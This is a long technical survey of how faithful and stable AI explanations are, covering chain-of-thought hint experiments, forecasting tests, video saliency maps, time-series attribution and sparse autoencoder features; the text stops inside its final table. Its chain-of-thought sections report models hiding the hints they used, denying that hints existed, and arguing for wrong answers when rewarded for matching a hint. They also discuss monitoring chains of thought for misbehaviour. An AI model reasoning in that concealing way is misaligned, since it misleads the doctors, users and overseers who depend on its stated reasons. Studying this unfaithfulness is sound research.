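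Averaged over all types of hint, Claude mentioned the hints it had used 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent. But for the group of prompts that included unauthorised access, Claude did so 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent. An average over hint types is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will mention any particular factor.

The chains that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Models also tended to disclose the hint less often on harder questions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, a 2026 paper on underreporting in chains of thought, describes a worse failure from earlier research, one that would mislead readers about the prompt as well as the model. Reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and demonstrably used the hint anyway.

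Anthropic's researchers suspected that the models left out hints partly because they seldom needed the chain of thought to reach an answer. To make Claude rely more on its written reasoning, they trained it on hard mathematics and programming problems, rewarding correct results. The rate at which Claude disclosed hints initially rose by a relative 63 per cent on one evaluation and 41 per cent on another. It then levelled off at 28 per cent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 20 per cent on GPQA, a harder set of science questions.

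In another experiment the researchers rewarded wrong answers that matched a hint. The model learned to choose them in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the test scenarios it mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. Instead, it often argued for the wrong answer in its chain of thought. Anthropic describes a question about which of four things increases cancer risk, with a hint pointing to fish. The model wrote a long case for fish without mentioning the hint. A reader who knew little about nutrition might find that case convincing, although the reward for following hints explains the answer much better.

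These experiments used multiple-choice questions, a small range of hints and models from only two companies. Real prompts also seldom contain a planted answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) extends the test to several families of open-weight reasoning models. It hypothesizes that whether a model discloses a hint depends on how it was trained, not only on its size, and that models in every family omit certain hints, such as metadata, more often than others. If the second hypothesis is right, anyone who relies on chains of thought will need a separate disclosure rate for each factor that matters to them.

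### Citing a factor without acting on it

The hint experiments show a model using a factor that it doesn't mention. A model can also cite a factor but give an answer that doesn't reflect it. *TimeLitmus* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in forecasting. In each case, the model gets a series of recent measurements and a written report of an event, and has to predict what happens next and explain its prediction.

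The finance cases combine share prices, returns and trading volumes with company news. The model chooses among a strong rise, a weak rise, a weak fall and a strong fall. The traffic cases combine road-sensor readings from before an incident with the incident report, and have three ordered levels of response.

The researchers made pairs of cases that differ in one respect and call for different predictions. A series edit changes only the history. For example, good earnings news should push a stable share price up strongly, but the rise should be weaker if the price has already climbed, because investors may have anticipated some of the news. An event edit changes only the event, perhaps from an incident on the hard shoulder to one that blocks several lanes. The model receives the two cases separately, so it can't tell that they form a pair. There are 436 pairs with series edits and 110 with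 event edits.

Gong and colleagues then compute two rates:

citation = share of pairs in which at least one of the two explanations mentions the edited factor

support = among those pairs, the share in which both predictions are correct

One pair of finance examples shows why to check both explanations and predictions. In both examples, a share price had fallen from 100 to 89.8 over 30 days, but an analyst downgraded the share in one and upgraded it in the other. In its explanations, the model MiniMax-M3 correctly described the downgrade as negative and the upgrade as positive, but it predicted a strong fall both times.

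The table gives the results for series edits in ten language models, most of them newer than those in Anthropic's experiments. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Traffic: citation | Traffic: support | Finance: citation | Finance: support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 94.1 | 18.8 | 22.3 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.9 | 21.6 | 11.0 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99.3 | 8.9 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
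| MiniMax-M3 | 99.3 | 11.1 | 54.7 | 12.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 98.5 | 17.2 | 22.7 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.3 | 9.2 | 38.0 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 11.0 | 39.3 | 16.1 |
| GLM-5 | 100.0 | 4.4 | 53.3 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.8 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.2 | 13.5 | 16.0 | 14.6 |

In traffic, eight of the ten models cited the edited factor in more than 90 per cent of pairs, but support was below 22 per cent for all of them. Citation also did not help tell the models apart. GPT-5.4 and Qwen-Plus both cited the edited event in every pair in both domains, but GPT-5.4's support on those edits was 5 per cent in finance and 63 per cent in traffic, while Qwen-Plus's was 61 per cent in finance and 13 per cent in traffic.

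The gap between citation and support does not measure the share of false explanations, because support requires two correct predictions and ordinary forecasting errors lower it too. Suppose the right answers in a traffic pair are level 1 and then level 3, and the model predicts level 2 and then level 3. Its prediction moved in the right direction when the history changed, but the pair counts as unsupported. Picking levels at random would get both right in one pair out of nine, or 11 per cent, and half the models did no better than that. The correct answers for these pairs come from rules based on finance and traffic research, so a model that used the history consistently but disagreed with a rule would also fail.

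Another of their measures helps to separate bad forecasting from a failure to respond to the edit. They multiply a model's accuracies on the two versions to get the share of pairs it would get right if its errors on them were independent, then subtract this from the share it actually got right. On the finance series edits, the difference was negative for all ten models, by 6 to 16 percentage points. We would expect this from a model that tends to repeat its prediction after the edit, since a repeated prediction can be right for only one of the two versions. On the traffic series edits, the difference was between −4.5 and +2.0 points. The low support there is close to what the models' error rates alone would produce, so it doesn't show whether they ignored the traffic history or used it badly. The largest gap between citation and support is therefore weaker evidence of unfaithful explanations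 than it appears. Counting how often the prediction changed at all would be more informative.

The prompts contained the information needed to answer. Three people who answered a matched sample got both versions right in 53 per cent of the finance series pairs and 47 per cent of the traffic pairs, compared with 20 and 30 per cent for the best model on each. The models were also often much better at recognising how two cases differed when they were given both together, so some of their failures came from not applying a distinction they could make.

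Further training on ordinary forecasts, each accompanied by the relevant evidence and a short rationale, made two of the smaller models better at selecting the right evidence but did not consistently improve their predictions on the edited pairs. In some cases the training made the model's confidence in the correct answer more sensitive to the event or the series without reliably changing the prediction. A factor can therefore have an influence that is too small to change the answer, and tests that measure only the answer will miss it.

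### When the model needs the written steps

Anthropic concedes that its questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought, and that on harder tasks a model may be unable to avoid mentioning its true reasoning. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes, so when a long calculation exceeds that limit, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. If it multiplies two long numbers by writing out partial products, those products are part of the computation, and changing one should change the answer.

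An evaluator can test whether a model needs its written reasoning for a task by making it answer immediately. If accuracy falls from 90 to 20 per cent, for example, the model needs the reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake shows which steps it needs. *Lie to Me* describes an earlier experiment of this sort on Claude models, in which the connection between the reasoning and the answer varied substantially from task to task.

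Anthropic's training experiment doesn't refute this argument. Disclosure levelled off even after Claude had learned to rely more on its reasoning, but the researchers trained Claude on hard problems and measured disclosure on MMLU and GPQA, whose questions it could answer without a chain of thought. The lower disclosure on harder questions isn't decisive either. A question can be hard because it requires an obscure fact, which writing out more steps will not supply.

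However, the argument covers only the steps that a model has to write down to do the task. To work out a patient's total dose over five days, the hospital's model might have to write down each day's amount, and the doctor could then check the calculation. The model may not need to write anything to decide whether the patient looks ill, so the nurse's note could sway that judgement without appearing in the text. Most of the factors that people worry about, such as a patient's ethnicity or a remark by a senior colleague, can likewise sway a decision without appearing in the text.

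OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), expects chains of thought to become less dependable for monitoring as models advance.

### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any account of a network's computation in a few sentences must leave things out. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, they found that many of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them in some models. Tests of written reasons therefore give conflicting results, as tests of attributions do. Sun proposes a framework for checking how reliable the existing tests of chains of thought are.

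Zaman and Srivastava also found that models mentioned hints much more often, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings, when they had a larger computing budget for their answers. They infer that tight limits on length cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

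More compute can be used to generate more chains as well as longer ones. If each chain independently has a 25 per cent chance of mentioning a hint, at least one of eight chains will mention it about 90 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75⁸). That would help an auditor who can sample the same case repeatedly, but a doctor who reads one chain still has only a 25 per cent chance of seeing the hint. With a disclosure rate of 2 per cent, as in Anthropic's reward experiment, eight chains would reveal it only about 15 per cent of the time.

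They also used causal mediation analysis, a method that separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect, to show that a hint can change the answer through the chain of thought even when the text never mentions it. For example, a hint towards fish might lead the model to write about contaminants in fish, and that argument might then lead it to choose fish. The chain of thought would correctly show the last stage of this process but omit the hint that started it.

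Whether that is good enough depends on what the reader wants to know. A student can check the argument about fish without knowing about the hint. A doctor who wants to know why this patient received a high rating needs to know about the nurse's note, and an explanation that omits it is inadequate for her, whether we call it incomplete or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that omitting a hint does not by itself prove a chain of thought unfaithful.

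In the position paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that current chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Despite the opposing titles, the two sides agree on a good deal. Zaman and Srivastava want a wider set of tests, including causal mediation and deliberate corruption of the chain. Barez and colleagues want researchers to verify a chain before treating it as an explanation, and to report the results of that verification with any claim based on the chain. They would still use chains of thought for communication and monitoring.

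A chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even when it isn't faithful enough to serve as an explanation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and other institutions, recommends reading chains for signs of intended misbehaviour. It accepts that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and recommends using other safety methods as well. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring chains can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. A monitor that catches a quarter of problems is worth having if the alternative catches fewer, but an explanation that identifies the decisive factor in a quarter of cases is much less useful to a patient, who can't tell whether their own case is one of them.

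Researchers can instead base the written reasons on separate evidence about the model. Sun develops two techniques that do this by using highlighted parts of the input to guide the text. The text can then be no more faithful than the highlights, which need the same tests as any other attributions. Developers can also train a model to explain itself, but they must then keep its explanations accurate as its behaviour shifts.

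A hospital that wants to use a model's written reasons now can at least test them on the factors it cares about. It could take 500 past records, remove the nurse's note from each, and report how often the rating changed and how often the original reasons mentioned the note. It could do the same for age, ward and hour of admission. The results would apply only to that model and those records, and would miss any influence the hospital did not test.

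## Should an explanation stay steady from one moment to the next?

The hospital model scores each patient every hour, so the doctor sees a series of explanations and will notice if they change abruptly. Suppose the model has only two inputs, A and B. At hour 1 only A affects the score, so the correct attribution is (1, 0). At hour 2 only B affects it, so the correct attribution is (0, 1). A developer who finds this change confusing averages the two attributions and shows the doctor (0.5, 0.5) at hour 2.

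One measure of steadiness is the cosine similarity between successive attributions. It is 1 if the inputs keep the same relative scores and 0 if no input has a nonzero score in both attributions. For the attributions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.5 ÷ √0.5, or about 0.71.

| Explanation shown at hour 2 | Similarity to hour 1 | Similarity to the correct hour-2 attribution |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), correct | 0 | 1 |
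| (0.5, 0.5), smoothed | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (1, 0), repeated from hour 1 | 1 | 0 |

Smoothing raises the similarity from 0 to 0.71, but it gives half the credit to an input that no longer matters. Repeating the first explanation raises the similarity to 1, but that explanation is now completely wrong. Similarity alone therefore gives higher scores to explanations that stay steady when they should change. The temporal score in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* has the same weakness, because it depends on the average drift between consecutive attributions.

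Smoothing can still make an explanation more accurate. Suppose the method estimates A's share of the attribution with a random error of typical size σ each hour, and the errors are independent. If A's true share stays the same, averaging the estimates from two hours halves the expected squared error, from σ² to σ²/2. If the true share changes by d, the average is also off by d/2, and the expected squared error becomes σ²/2 + d²/4. Smoothing then improves the hour-2 explanation only if d is less than about 1.4σ, or 0.14 for a typical error of 0.1, and makes it worse if d is larger. To tell whether smoothing would help, the developer would have to know how much A's true share changed, which is what the explanation was supposed to show.

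This may be why *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP* (2026) found no loss of faithfulness from smoothing. Its method, T-SHAP, smooths SHAP scores over time for a model that detects falls from the positions of a person's joints. Removing the combinations of joint and moment that T-SHAP ranked highest reduced the model's confidence more than removing those that ordinary SHAP ranked highest. The model's reasons probably change little between neighbouring frames of someone walking, so averaging the scores mostly removes noise. The reasons are likely to change most during the fall itself, which is brief, so a good average faithfulness score over whole sequences could hide errors in the few frames a carer would want explained.

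### Saliency maps that follow the action

Lin and colleagues built their steadier saliency maps on extremal perturbation, a method that other researchers had developed for images. It searches for a small part of the input that is enough to preserve the model's prediction. The search uses a mask, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel and determines how much to blur it. The best mask maximises:

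(model's score for its label on the masked video) − λ × (penalty for marking the wrong amount of video)

The penalty sorts the mask's values and compares them with a list that has the required number of ones and zeros, so the user can ask for a set share of the video, such as a tenth. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight. At each step, the method calculates how a small change in each mask value would affect this total, then adjusts the mask to increase it.

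The resulting masks tend to look scattered because networks can respond to fine patterns that look like noise to people, and the search will include these patterns if they raise the score. Lin and colleagues therefore filter each adjustment before applying it. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the adjustment as a sum of waves across the height, width and duration of the video. Slow waves describe large shapes and gradual movement, while fast waves describe edges, texture and flicker. The method keeps a chosen share of the slowest waves, sometimes with a smaller share of the fastest, and discards the rest. Because the transform is linear, filtering every adjustment has the same effect as filtering the mask.

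Unlike averaging finished maps, this method still searches for a mask that preserves the prediction, but only among masks built from the permitted waves. If the model suddenly switches from using one part of the scene to using another, the filter may remove some of the detail needed to show the switch.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on videos of 24 kinds of action, in which people had drawn boxes around the person or object involved. They explained two models. R(2+1)D uses filters that span several frames, while TSM uses filters on single frames and captures less information about time. The table gives, as percentages, the model's accuracy when given only what each explanation highlights and the researchers' score for spatiotemporal consistency. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap by weighting a layer's activations by their influence on the output. STEP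 is an earlier version of extremal perturbation for video.

| Method | R(2+1)D: accuracy | R(2+1)D: consistency | TSM: accuracy | TSM: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 58.3 | 35.1 | 74.8 | 17.4 |
| Extremal perturbation | 61.7 | 63.8 | 63.0 | 70.6 |
| STEP | 67.1 | 63.8 | 65.2 | 73.9 |
| Frequency-filtered version | 73.4 | 67.0 | 71.0 | 74.6 |

On R(2+1)D, the filtered method leads on both retained accuracy and consistency, so there is no trade-off between them. On TSM, Grad-CAM++ retains more accuracy than the filtered method but has a far lower consistency score. The researchers attribute this partly to the videos, whose backgrounds often reveal the action. For example, a model can recognise gymnastics from the gym, so a map that concentrates on the gymnast leaves out some of what the model used.

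The consistency score counts the pixels inside the human-drawn boxes to which the mask gives a high enough value. It never compares one frame with the next, so it doesn't measure change over time, and shuffling the frames along with their maps and boxes wouldn't alter it. In a separate experiment on first-person cooking videos, the researchers varied how many slow waves they kept. Keeping only the slowest tenth gave a consistency of 55.5, lower than the 58.0 for unfiltered extremal perturbation. Keeping 70 per cent gave the best result, 67.8. A measure of smoothness would probably have favoured the heaviest filtering.

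The boxes show where people expect the evidence to be. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) warn in *Don't Get Me Wrong* that tests of this kind can ignore whether a saliency map captures the model's behaviour, and can hide its reliance on the wrong evidence. If TSM recognises gymnastics from the gym, a faithful map should score low.

The cooking videos also contain a clear case of false steadiness. The object the model has to recognise isn't visible in every frame, but the filtered method marks something in every frame. In one example, it follows a cupboard for most of the scene, then highlights a different piece of furniture. Lin and colleagues blame this for the method's lower accuracy on these videos, 44.4 per cent against 48.0 for Grad-CAM, and suggest that future versions should mark only the frames that matter.

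When *READ* (2026), a newer method, and a competing method each mark a sixteenth of a video, *READ* marks more compact regions in fewer frames, and its attribution maps change with the action instead of repeating a fixed pattern. This improves on marking every frame, but the action on the screen and the model's reasons can each change without the other.

*When, Where, and Why* (2026) finds the moment in a video of a face that most affects a language model's answer. To test whether the explanation depends on an arbitrary sampling choice, it repeats the calculation with different gaps between the sampled frames and checks whether the resulting curves of importance agree. It also randomises the model's weights to test whether the curve depends on what the model learned. Neither test shows whether the curve changes at the right moments.

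### Explanations of a beating heart

*A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation* (Noh and Chan, 2026) measures change between frames directly. Its models outline the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in ultrasound videos. Doctors use the outlines to estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Because the ventricle shrinks and expands, even a correct map of it should change a little between frames.

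The researchers compared an ordinary network, a 2D U-Net that sees one frame at a time, with networks that combine information from five frames. They trained five versions of the second kind, using every frame or every fourth, sixth, eighth or tenth. All the models were about equally accurate. The researchers then made Grad-CAM heatmaps and calculated four measures for each sequence of five maps:

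- Saliency consistency is the average correlation between successive maps.
- Centroid motion is the average distance that a map's centre of mass moves between frames.
- Mask overlap is the share of the map's activation that falls inside the ventricle.
- Temporal overlap compares the most active fifth of one map with that of the next, dividing the area they share by the area they cover together.

They made maps at three points in the five-frame networks: the encoder bottleneck, before the network combines the frames; the temporal bottleneck, after it combines them; and Decoder3, a layer close to the output. The table gives the results for every eighth frame, averaged over the 2,552 test samples.

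| Source of the maps | Saliency consistency | Centroid motion | Mask overlap | Temporal overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder bottleneck | 0.12 | 20.0 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Temporal bottleneck | 0.24 | 15.1 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Decoder3 | 0.93 | 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Single-frame U-Net | 0.90 | 2.1 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The first three rows of the table describe the same network, but the maps from its late layer look very steady and those from its two bottlenecks look erratic. Noh and Chan say their measures can't show whether the bottleneck maps vary because the network's internal representation changes or because Grad-CAM is unstable there. Some variation is expected, since the network is supposed to update its representation as it takes in more frames.

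The two sets of maps are also hard to compare because they were made differently. Decoder3 gives only one map per run of the network, so the researchers ran it five times, each time centred on a different frame, and the five maps explain five predictions. The five maps from a bottleneck all come from one run and show how each frame contributed to a single prediction, the outline of the ventricle in the middle frame. The middle frame may well contribute differently from its neighbours, which would lower the similarity of the bottleneck maps even if they were all accurate.

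Steady maps are also weak evidence of how a network handles time. The single-frame U-Net has no memory of earlier frames, but its maps had a consistency of 0.99 when it was given every frame, presumably because neighbouring ultrasound frames look nearly alike. With every tenth frame, consistency fell to 0.89 for the U-Net and from nearly 1 to 0.92 for Decoder3. Some of that drop is probably appropriate, because the heart has more time to move between the sampled frames. Which network appears steadier also depends on the measure, since at every spacing Decoder3 had the higher saliency consistency and the U-Net had the higher temporal overlap.

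Noh and Chan propose comparing the maps with an independent measure of the heart's movement, such as optical flow, which estimates how each part of an image moves from one frame to the next. This would show whether the maps change when the heart moves, which is more informative than how similar the maps are from frame to frame. But optical flow doesn't measure what the network responds to. If the network responded to a flickering artefact at the edge of the image, a faithful map would change even when the heart hardly moved.

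### The same readings in a different window

Time-series models often receive a sliding window, such as the last 24 hourly readings. An hour later, the window contains 23 of the same readings and a new one. If the new explanation ranks the 23 shared readings in a completely different order of importance, the user may wonder whether to believe either explanation.

Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested this by moving the same data within a larger input. They placed each series at the top, middle or bottom of one column in a four-column table and filled the other cells with random noise. They then checked whether the explanations ranked the series' cells in the same order in all three positions. They applied three attribution methods to an LSTM, which reads a series step by step and carries a memory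 forward; a TCN, which applies filters along the series; and a Transformer, which uses attention.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings have every pair of items in the same order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Across five datasets and the three methods, the average τ ranged from 0.48 to 0.95 for the LSTM and from −0.11 to 0.48 for the other two networks.

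The researchers also calculated recall, the share of the cells containing real data that an explanation ranked near the top. Picking as many cells at random as contain real data would give a recall of about 0.15. On data about power demand, a method that measures the effect of scrambling each input was steady for the LSTM, with a τ of 0.94, but the cells it ranked near the top were almost all noise. Its recall was 0.04 with the real data at the top of the table and zero in the other two positions. A method that replaces inputs one by one found most of the real data in the same dataset, with a recall of 0.83 to 0.93 for the Transformer, even though it was unsteady, with a τ of −0.05.

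Balestra and colleagues explain that the LSTM concentrates on the last few time steps, so the attribution methods keep marking those steps regardless of where the real data are. These attributions might still be faithful, since noise in the last steps could change the LSTM's output without helping it classify anything. The recall figures reflect where the useful information was, which may differ from what the network responded to.

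Low agreement can also be interpreted in more than one way. A network can learn to use different readings depending on where the series appears in the table, and the rankings should then differ. The researchers partly allow for this by comparing the order of the readings instead of the size of their scores, because the surrounding data can legitimately change the size, but the data can change the order as well.

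### What recent time-series methods test

Löffler and colleagues had already scored nine attribution methods for time series on six separate properties, including faithfulness and stability. They found that the scores were independent of one another and that no method was best on all six. They called a method stable if it marks similar evidence in different examples of the same class, such as two recordings of the same gesture. They also measured robustness, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

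They also point out that a deletion test can favour methods that mark continuous stretches of readings. These methods have an advantage if the evaluator deletes a whole stretch around the highest-scoring moment, but not if the evaluator deletes single readings. A smoothed explanation marks stretches by design, so a claim that smoothing preserves faithfulness should hold on both tests.

The meanings of "stability" and "consistency" still vary widely across papers published in 2026. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) explains a model's predictions with concepts extracted from the input series. *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) explains each step of a forecast by scoring the past readings, or lags, that influenced it. *L2GTX* (2026) describes whole classes of time series by their typical trends and peaks.

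| Work | Test of faithfulness | Test of stability or consistency |
|---|---|---|
| *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP* | Remove the highest-ranked joint positions | Steadiness of explanations across time steps |
| Oublal and colleagues | Switch off the relevant concepts | Recovery of concepts from new combinations; explanations of new kinds of data |
| Li and colleagues | Replace the highest-ranked lags | Steadiness of the model's internal representation |
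| *L2GTX* | Faithfulness of the description of each class | Repeated runs with three seeds |

TimeSAE trains an SAE on the time series themselves instead of on a network's activations. The SAE breaks a series into a few active concepts and rebuilds the series from them. The faithfulness test switches off the concepts that the explanation calls relevant, rebuilds the series without them, and measures the squared change in the model's output. The altered series should look more like real data than one with zeros in it, which addresses a weakness of ordinary deletion tests. TimeSAE had the best average rank among eleven methods, although CounTS did better on heart recordings and on the movements of long jumpers.

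The faithfulness score compares the model's output for the original series with its output for the rebuilt one, so a poor reconstruction can raise the score even if the missing concepts had no effect. Oublal and colleagues train TimeSAE to preserve the model's output when it rebuilds a series, which should limit this problem. Without this part of the training, the score on an artificial dataset fell from 2.12 to 1.31, so poor reconstructions do not seem to cause the high scores.

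Another part of the training is called "consistency". The researchers combine concepts in new ways, build a series from each combination, and train the SAE to recover the same concepts from it. Leaving this step out lowered the faithfulness score by 24 per cent. The step helps the method handle unfamiliar data, but it has nothing to do with consistency over time. In the main experiments, the researchers don't measure whether the concepts change appropriately from one window to the next.

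NVExplain measures how far the model's embedding, the list of numbers that summarises the current window inside the model, moves each time the window advances one step. It turns these movements into a score for every lag and every step of the forecast. To test faithfulness, the researchers replace the highest-ranked lags with average values. A forecast step passes if this changes it enough, and by more than replacing random or low-ranked lags does.

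The simpler version of NVExplain passed this test at 96 per cent of forecast steps on weather data, compared with 65 per cent for TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences. On data about influenza-like illness, it passed at 67 per cent of steps, while integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one, passed at 76 per cent.

To test stability, Li and colleagues measured how much the embedding changed when they changed the input slightly, and how smoothly it moved over time. Unstable embeddings could make the explanations less reliable, but neither test measures the explanations themselves. A less stable embedding also didn't necessarily mean less faithful explanations. On the electricity dataset ETTh1, the embedding was about twenty times as sensitive as on the next most sensitive dataset, yet NVExplain was most faithful there, at 99 per cent.

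The published formula suggests a possible reason. NVExplain scores the lags with a running total of the embedding's movements, giving older movements less weight. None of the terms can be negative, so the total never falls, and the lags always rank in the same order, whatever the series or the model. The embedding affects only how quickly the scores rise along the list. If the software follows the formula, the faithfulness test replaces the same lags every time. The researchers' example map puts most of its weight on recent lags. Recent readings usually matter most in a forecast, so a fixed preference for them could do well on the test without describing the model. Comparing NVExplain with a rule that always picks the latest readings would show whether this is the case, but the researchers compared it only with random scores, attention weights, integrated gradients and TimeSHAP.

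This also affects how we should read the smooth maps, because a map whose order never changes will look smooth even when the model's reasons do change. On the weather data, the researchers' measure of fragmentation was 0.010 for NVExplain and 0.474 for TimeSHAP. They reasonably treat smoothness as a sign that a map is easy to read and leave tests with users to later work.

"Time consistency" has yet another meaning in game theory, which an earlier method, Time Consistent SHAP, borrowed. According to *TempShap* (2026), that method applies the idea by recalculating the scores separately for successive opening stretches of a series. This meaning concerns how a method divides credit over time, not whether its explanations follow changes in the model's reasons.

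### Comparing two kinds of change

Measuring temporal consistency requires two quantities: how much the explanation changed, and how much the model's reasons changed. Lin and colleagues, Noh and Chan, and Balestra and colleagues measured aspects of the explanation without an independent measure of the model's reasons at each moment. In the hospital, an evaluator could obtain one by replacing each input at both hours and recording the effect on the score. If e is an input's score in the explanation and r is its measured effect, on the same scale, then:

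change error = sum over inputs of |(e at hour 2 − e at hour 1) − (r at hour 2 − r at hour 1)|

In the two-hour example, the measured effects change by −1 for A and +1 for B. The correct explanation changes by the same amounts, so its error is 0. The smoothed explanation changes by only half as much and has an error of 1. Repeating the first explanation gives an error of 2. The error would also be 2 if the reasons had stayed at (1, 0) and the explanation had jumped to (0, 1), so the measure penalises a false change as heavily as a missed one.

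Evaluators need to report a faithfulness score alongside the change error, because an explanation that is wrong by the same amount every hour has a change error of 0. They also need to rerun the explanation at each hour to separate real changes from noise.

Rizzo, Conati and colleagues took a similar precaution in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Saliency-based Explanations for Deep Learning Models for Temporal Colour Constancy* (2022), when they tested a model that corrects the colours in video. They replaced the weights it had learned for different parts of the video with random ones and checked whether its accuracy fell. Unchanged accuracy would suggest that the model made no use of the learned weights, but only if the random ones were different enough, so they also measured how far apart the two sets were. Attention weights failed their tests, while "confidence" weights, which the model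 learns together with its other internal maps, passed. The hospital needs to make the same two kinds of measurement, but to compare two moments instead of two sets of weights.

The hardest part is measuring r, because backup inputs can mislead the evaluator as well as the explanation method. Suppose the model relies on the arm cuff at one hour and the arterial line at a later hour, but either reading alone could support the score at both times. Removing just one reading leaves the score unchanged at both hours, so the evaluator records no change in the reasons. If an explanation correctly moves from the cuff to the line, the evaluator then counts it as unstable. Replacing both readings together would show that blood pressure matters, but not which reading the model used. To find that out, the evaluator would have to intervene at both hours on the activations that carry each reading through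 the network.

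## Are the concepts found inside a language model stable?

Suppose the hospital's language model reads patients' notes, and a researcher finds a pattern in its activations that she labels "kidney failure". She could follow the pattern from one sentence to the next, or compare how active it is in January and in June. Both results depend partly on the tool that found the pattern. That tool is often a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and two SAEs trained on the same model can produce different lists of concepts.

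### How an SAE finds and labels features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer represents a token as a list of activations, with 2,304 numbers per token in Google's small model Gemma-2-2B. An SAE rewrites this list, x, as a much longer list, f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to recover x from f:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

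The first line is the encoder. W_enc and b_enc are learned weights, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. In a TopK SAE, σ keeps only the k largest entries. The second line is the decoder. Each entry of f has its own direction in the model's activations, called a feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its entry and adds the results to get x̂, the reconstruction of x. An SAE with 16,000 features and k = 20 describes each token with 20 of them.

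Training adjusts the weights to minimise:

loss = (squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (penalty for active features)

A TopK SAE doesn't need the penalty because it already limits the number of active features. This loss does not require a feature to mean something to people or to match a step in the model's computation. Researchers hope that features will do both if only a few are active at once.

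Features come without labels, so researchers usually have a language model write them. In *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, a language model reads passages in which a feature is active, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a label. A second language model, the judge, reads the label and 14 unmarked passages and predicts which of them activate the feature. Four of the passages are known to activate it, and the other ten are random. The label's score is the accuracy of these predictions. If none of the random passages activates the feature, a judge that always answers "no" scores 10 out of 14, or 0.71, so a score of 0.83 is only about 0.12 higher than that.

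Language models seem to be reasonable substitutes for human judges on this task. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a change to SAE training, compared its language-model judge with people and found a 97.3 per cent match and a correlation of 0.74. But a good label score does not show that the model being studied learned the concept. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Those SAEs could still achieve high label scores.

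### Features that stay active along a text

Ordinary SAEs treat each token separately. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that this is why so many SAE features describe local patterns, such as the word "The" at the start of a sentence. In a sentence about photosynthesis, the topic stays the same throughout, while "plural noun" applies to only a few tokens. Their temporal SAE therefore reserves the first 20 per cent of its features for high-level information, meant to cover topic and context, and the rest for low-level information, meant to cover grammar and word choice.

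The training has to produce this division without labelled examples. One part of the loss rewards the high-level features for reconstructing the activations by themselves, and another rewards all the features for doing so together, which leaves the low-level features to fill in what is missing. The last part, the contrastive loss, applies only to the high-level features. It takes a batch of neighbouring token pairs, each from a different place in the training text, and calculates for each pair:

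contrastive loss = −log [ exp(similarity to the previous token in the same pair) ÷ (sum of exp(similarity to the previous token) over all pairs in the batch) ]

Similarity here is the cosine similarity of the high-level features. Suppose a batch contains two pairs, and a token's features have a similarity of 0.9 to those of the token before it and 0.1 to those from the other pair. The loss is about 0.37. If the features were the same everywhere, both similarities would be 1 and the loss would rise to 0.69. The comparison with other texts therefore stops the SAE from keeping its high-level features steady by making them constant.

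Bhalla and colleagues measure smoothness relative to the change in the model's activations:

smoothness score = largest value along the text of (change in the feature's activation from one token to the next) ÷ (distance the model's activations moved)

If a feature's activation jumps by 3 while the model's activations move a distance of 20, the ratio is 0.15. They average this ratio over the features that are active in the text, then over texts. A lower score means smoother features. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B. The Matryoshka SAE also trains a first group of features to reconstruct the activations on its own, but without the contrastive loss. BatchTopK is a TopK SAE that applies its limit to a whole batch of tokens rather than to each token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

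| SAE | Smoothness, all features | Smoothness, high-level | Smoothness, low-level | Explained variance | Label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
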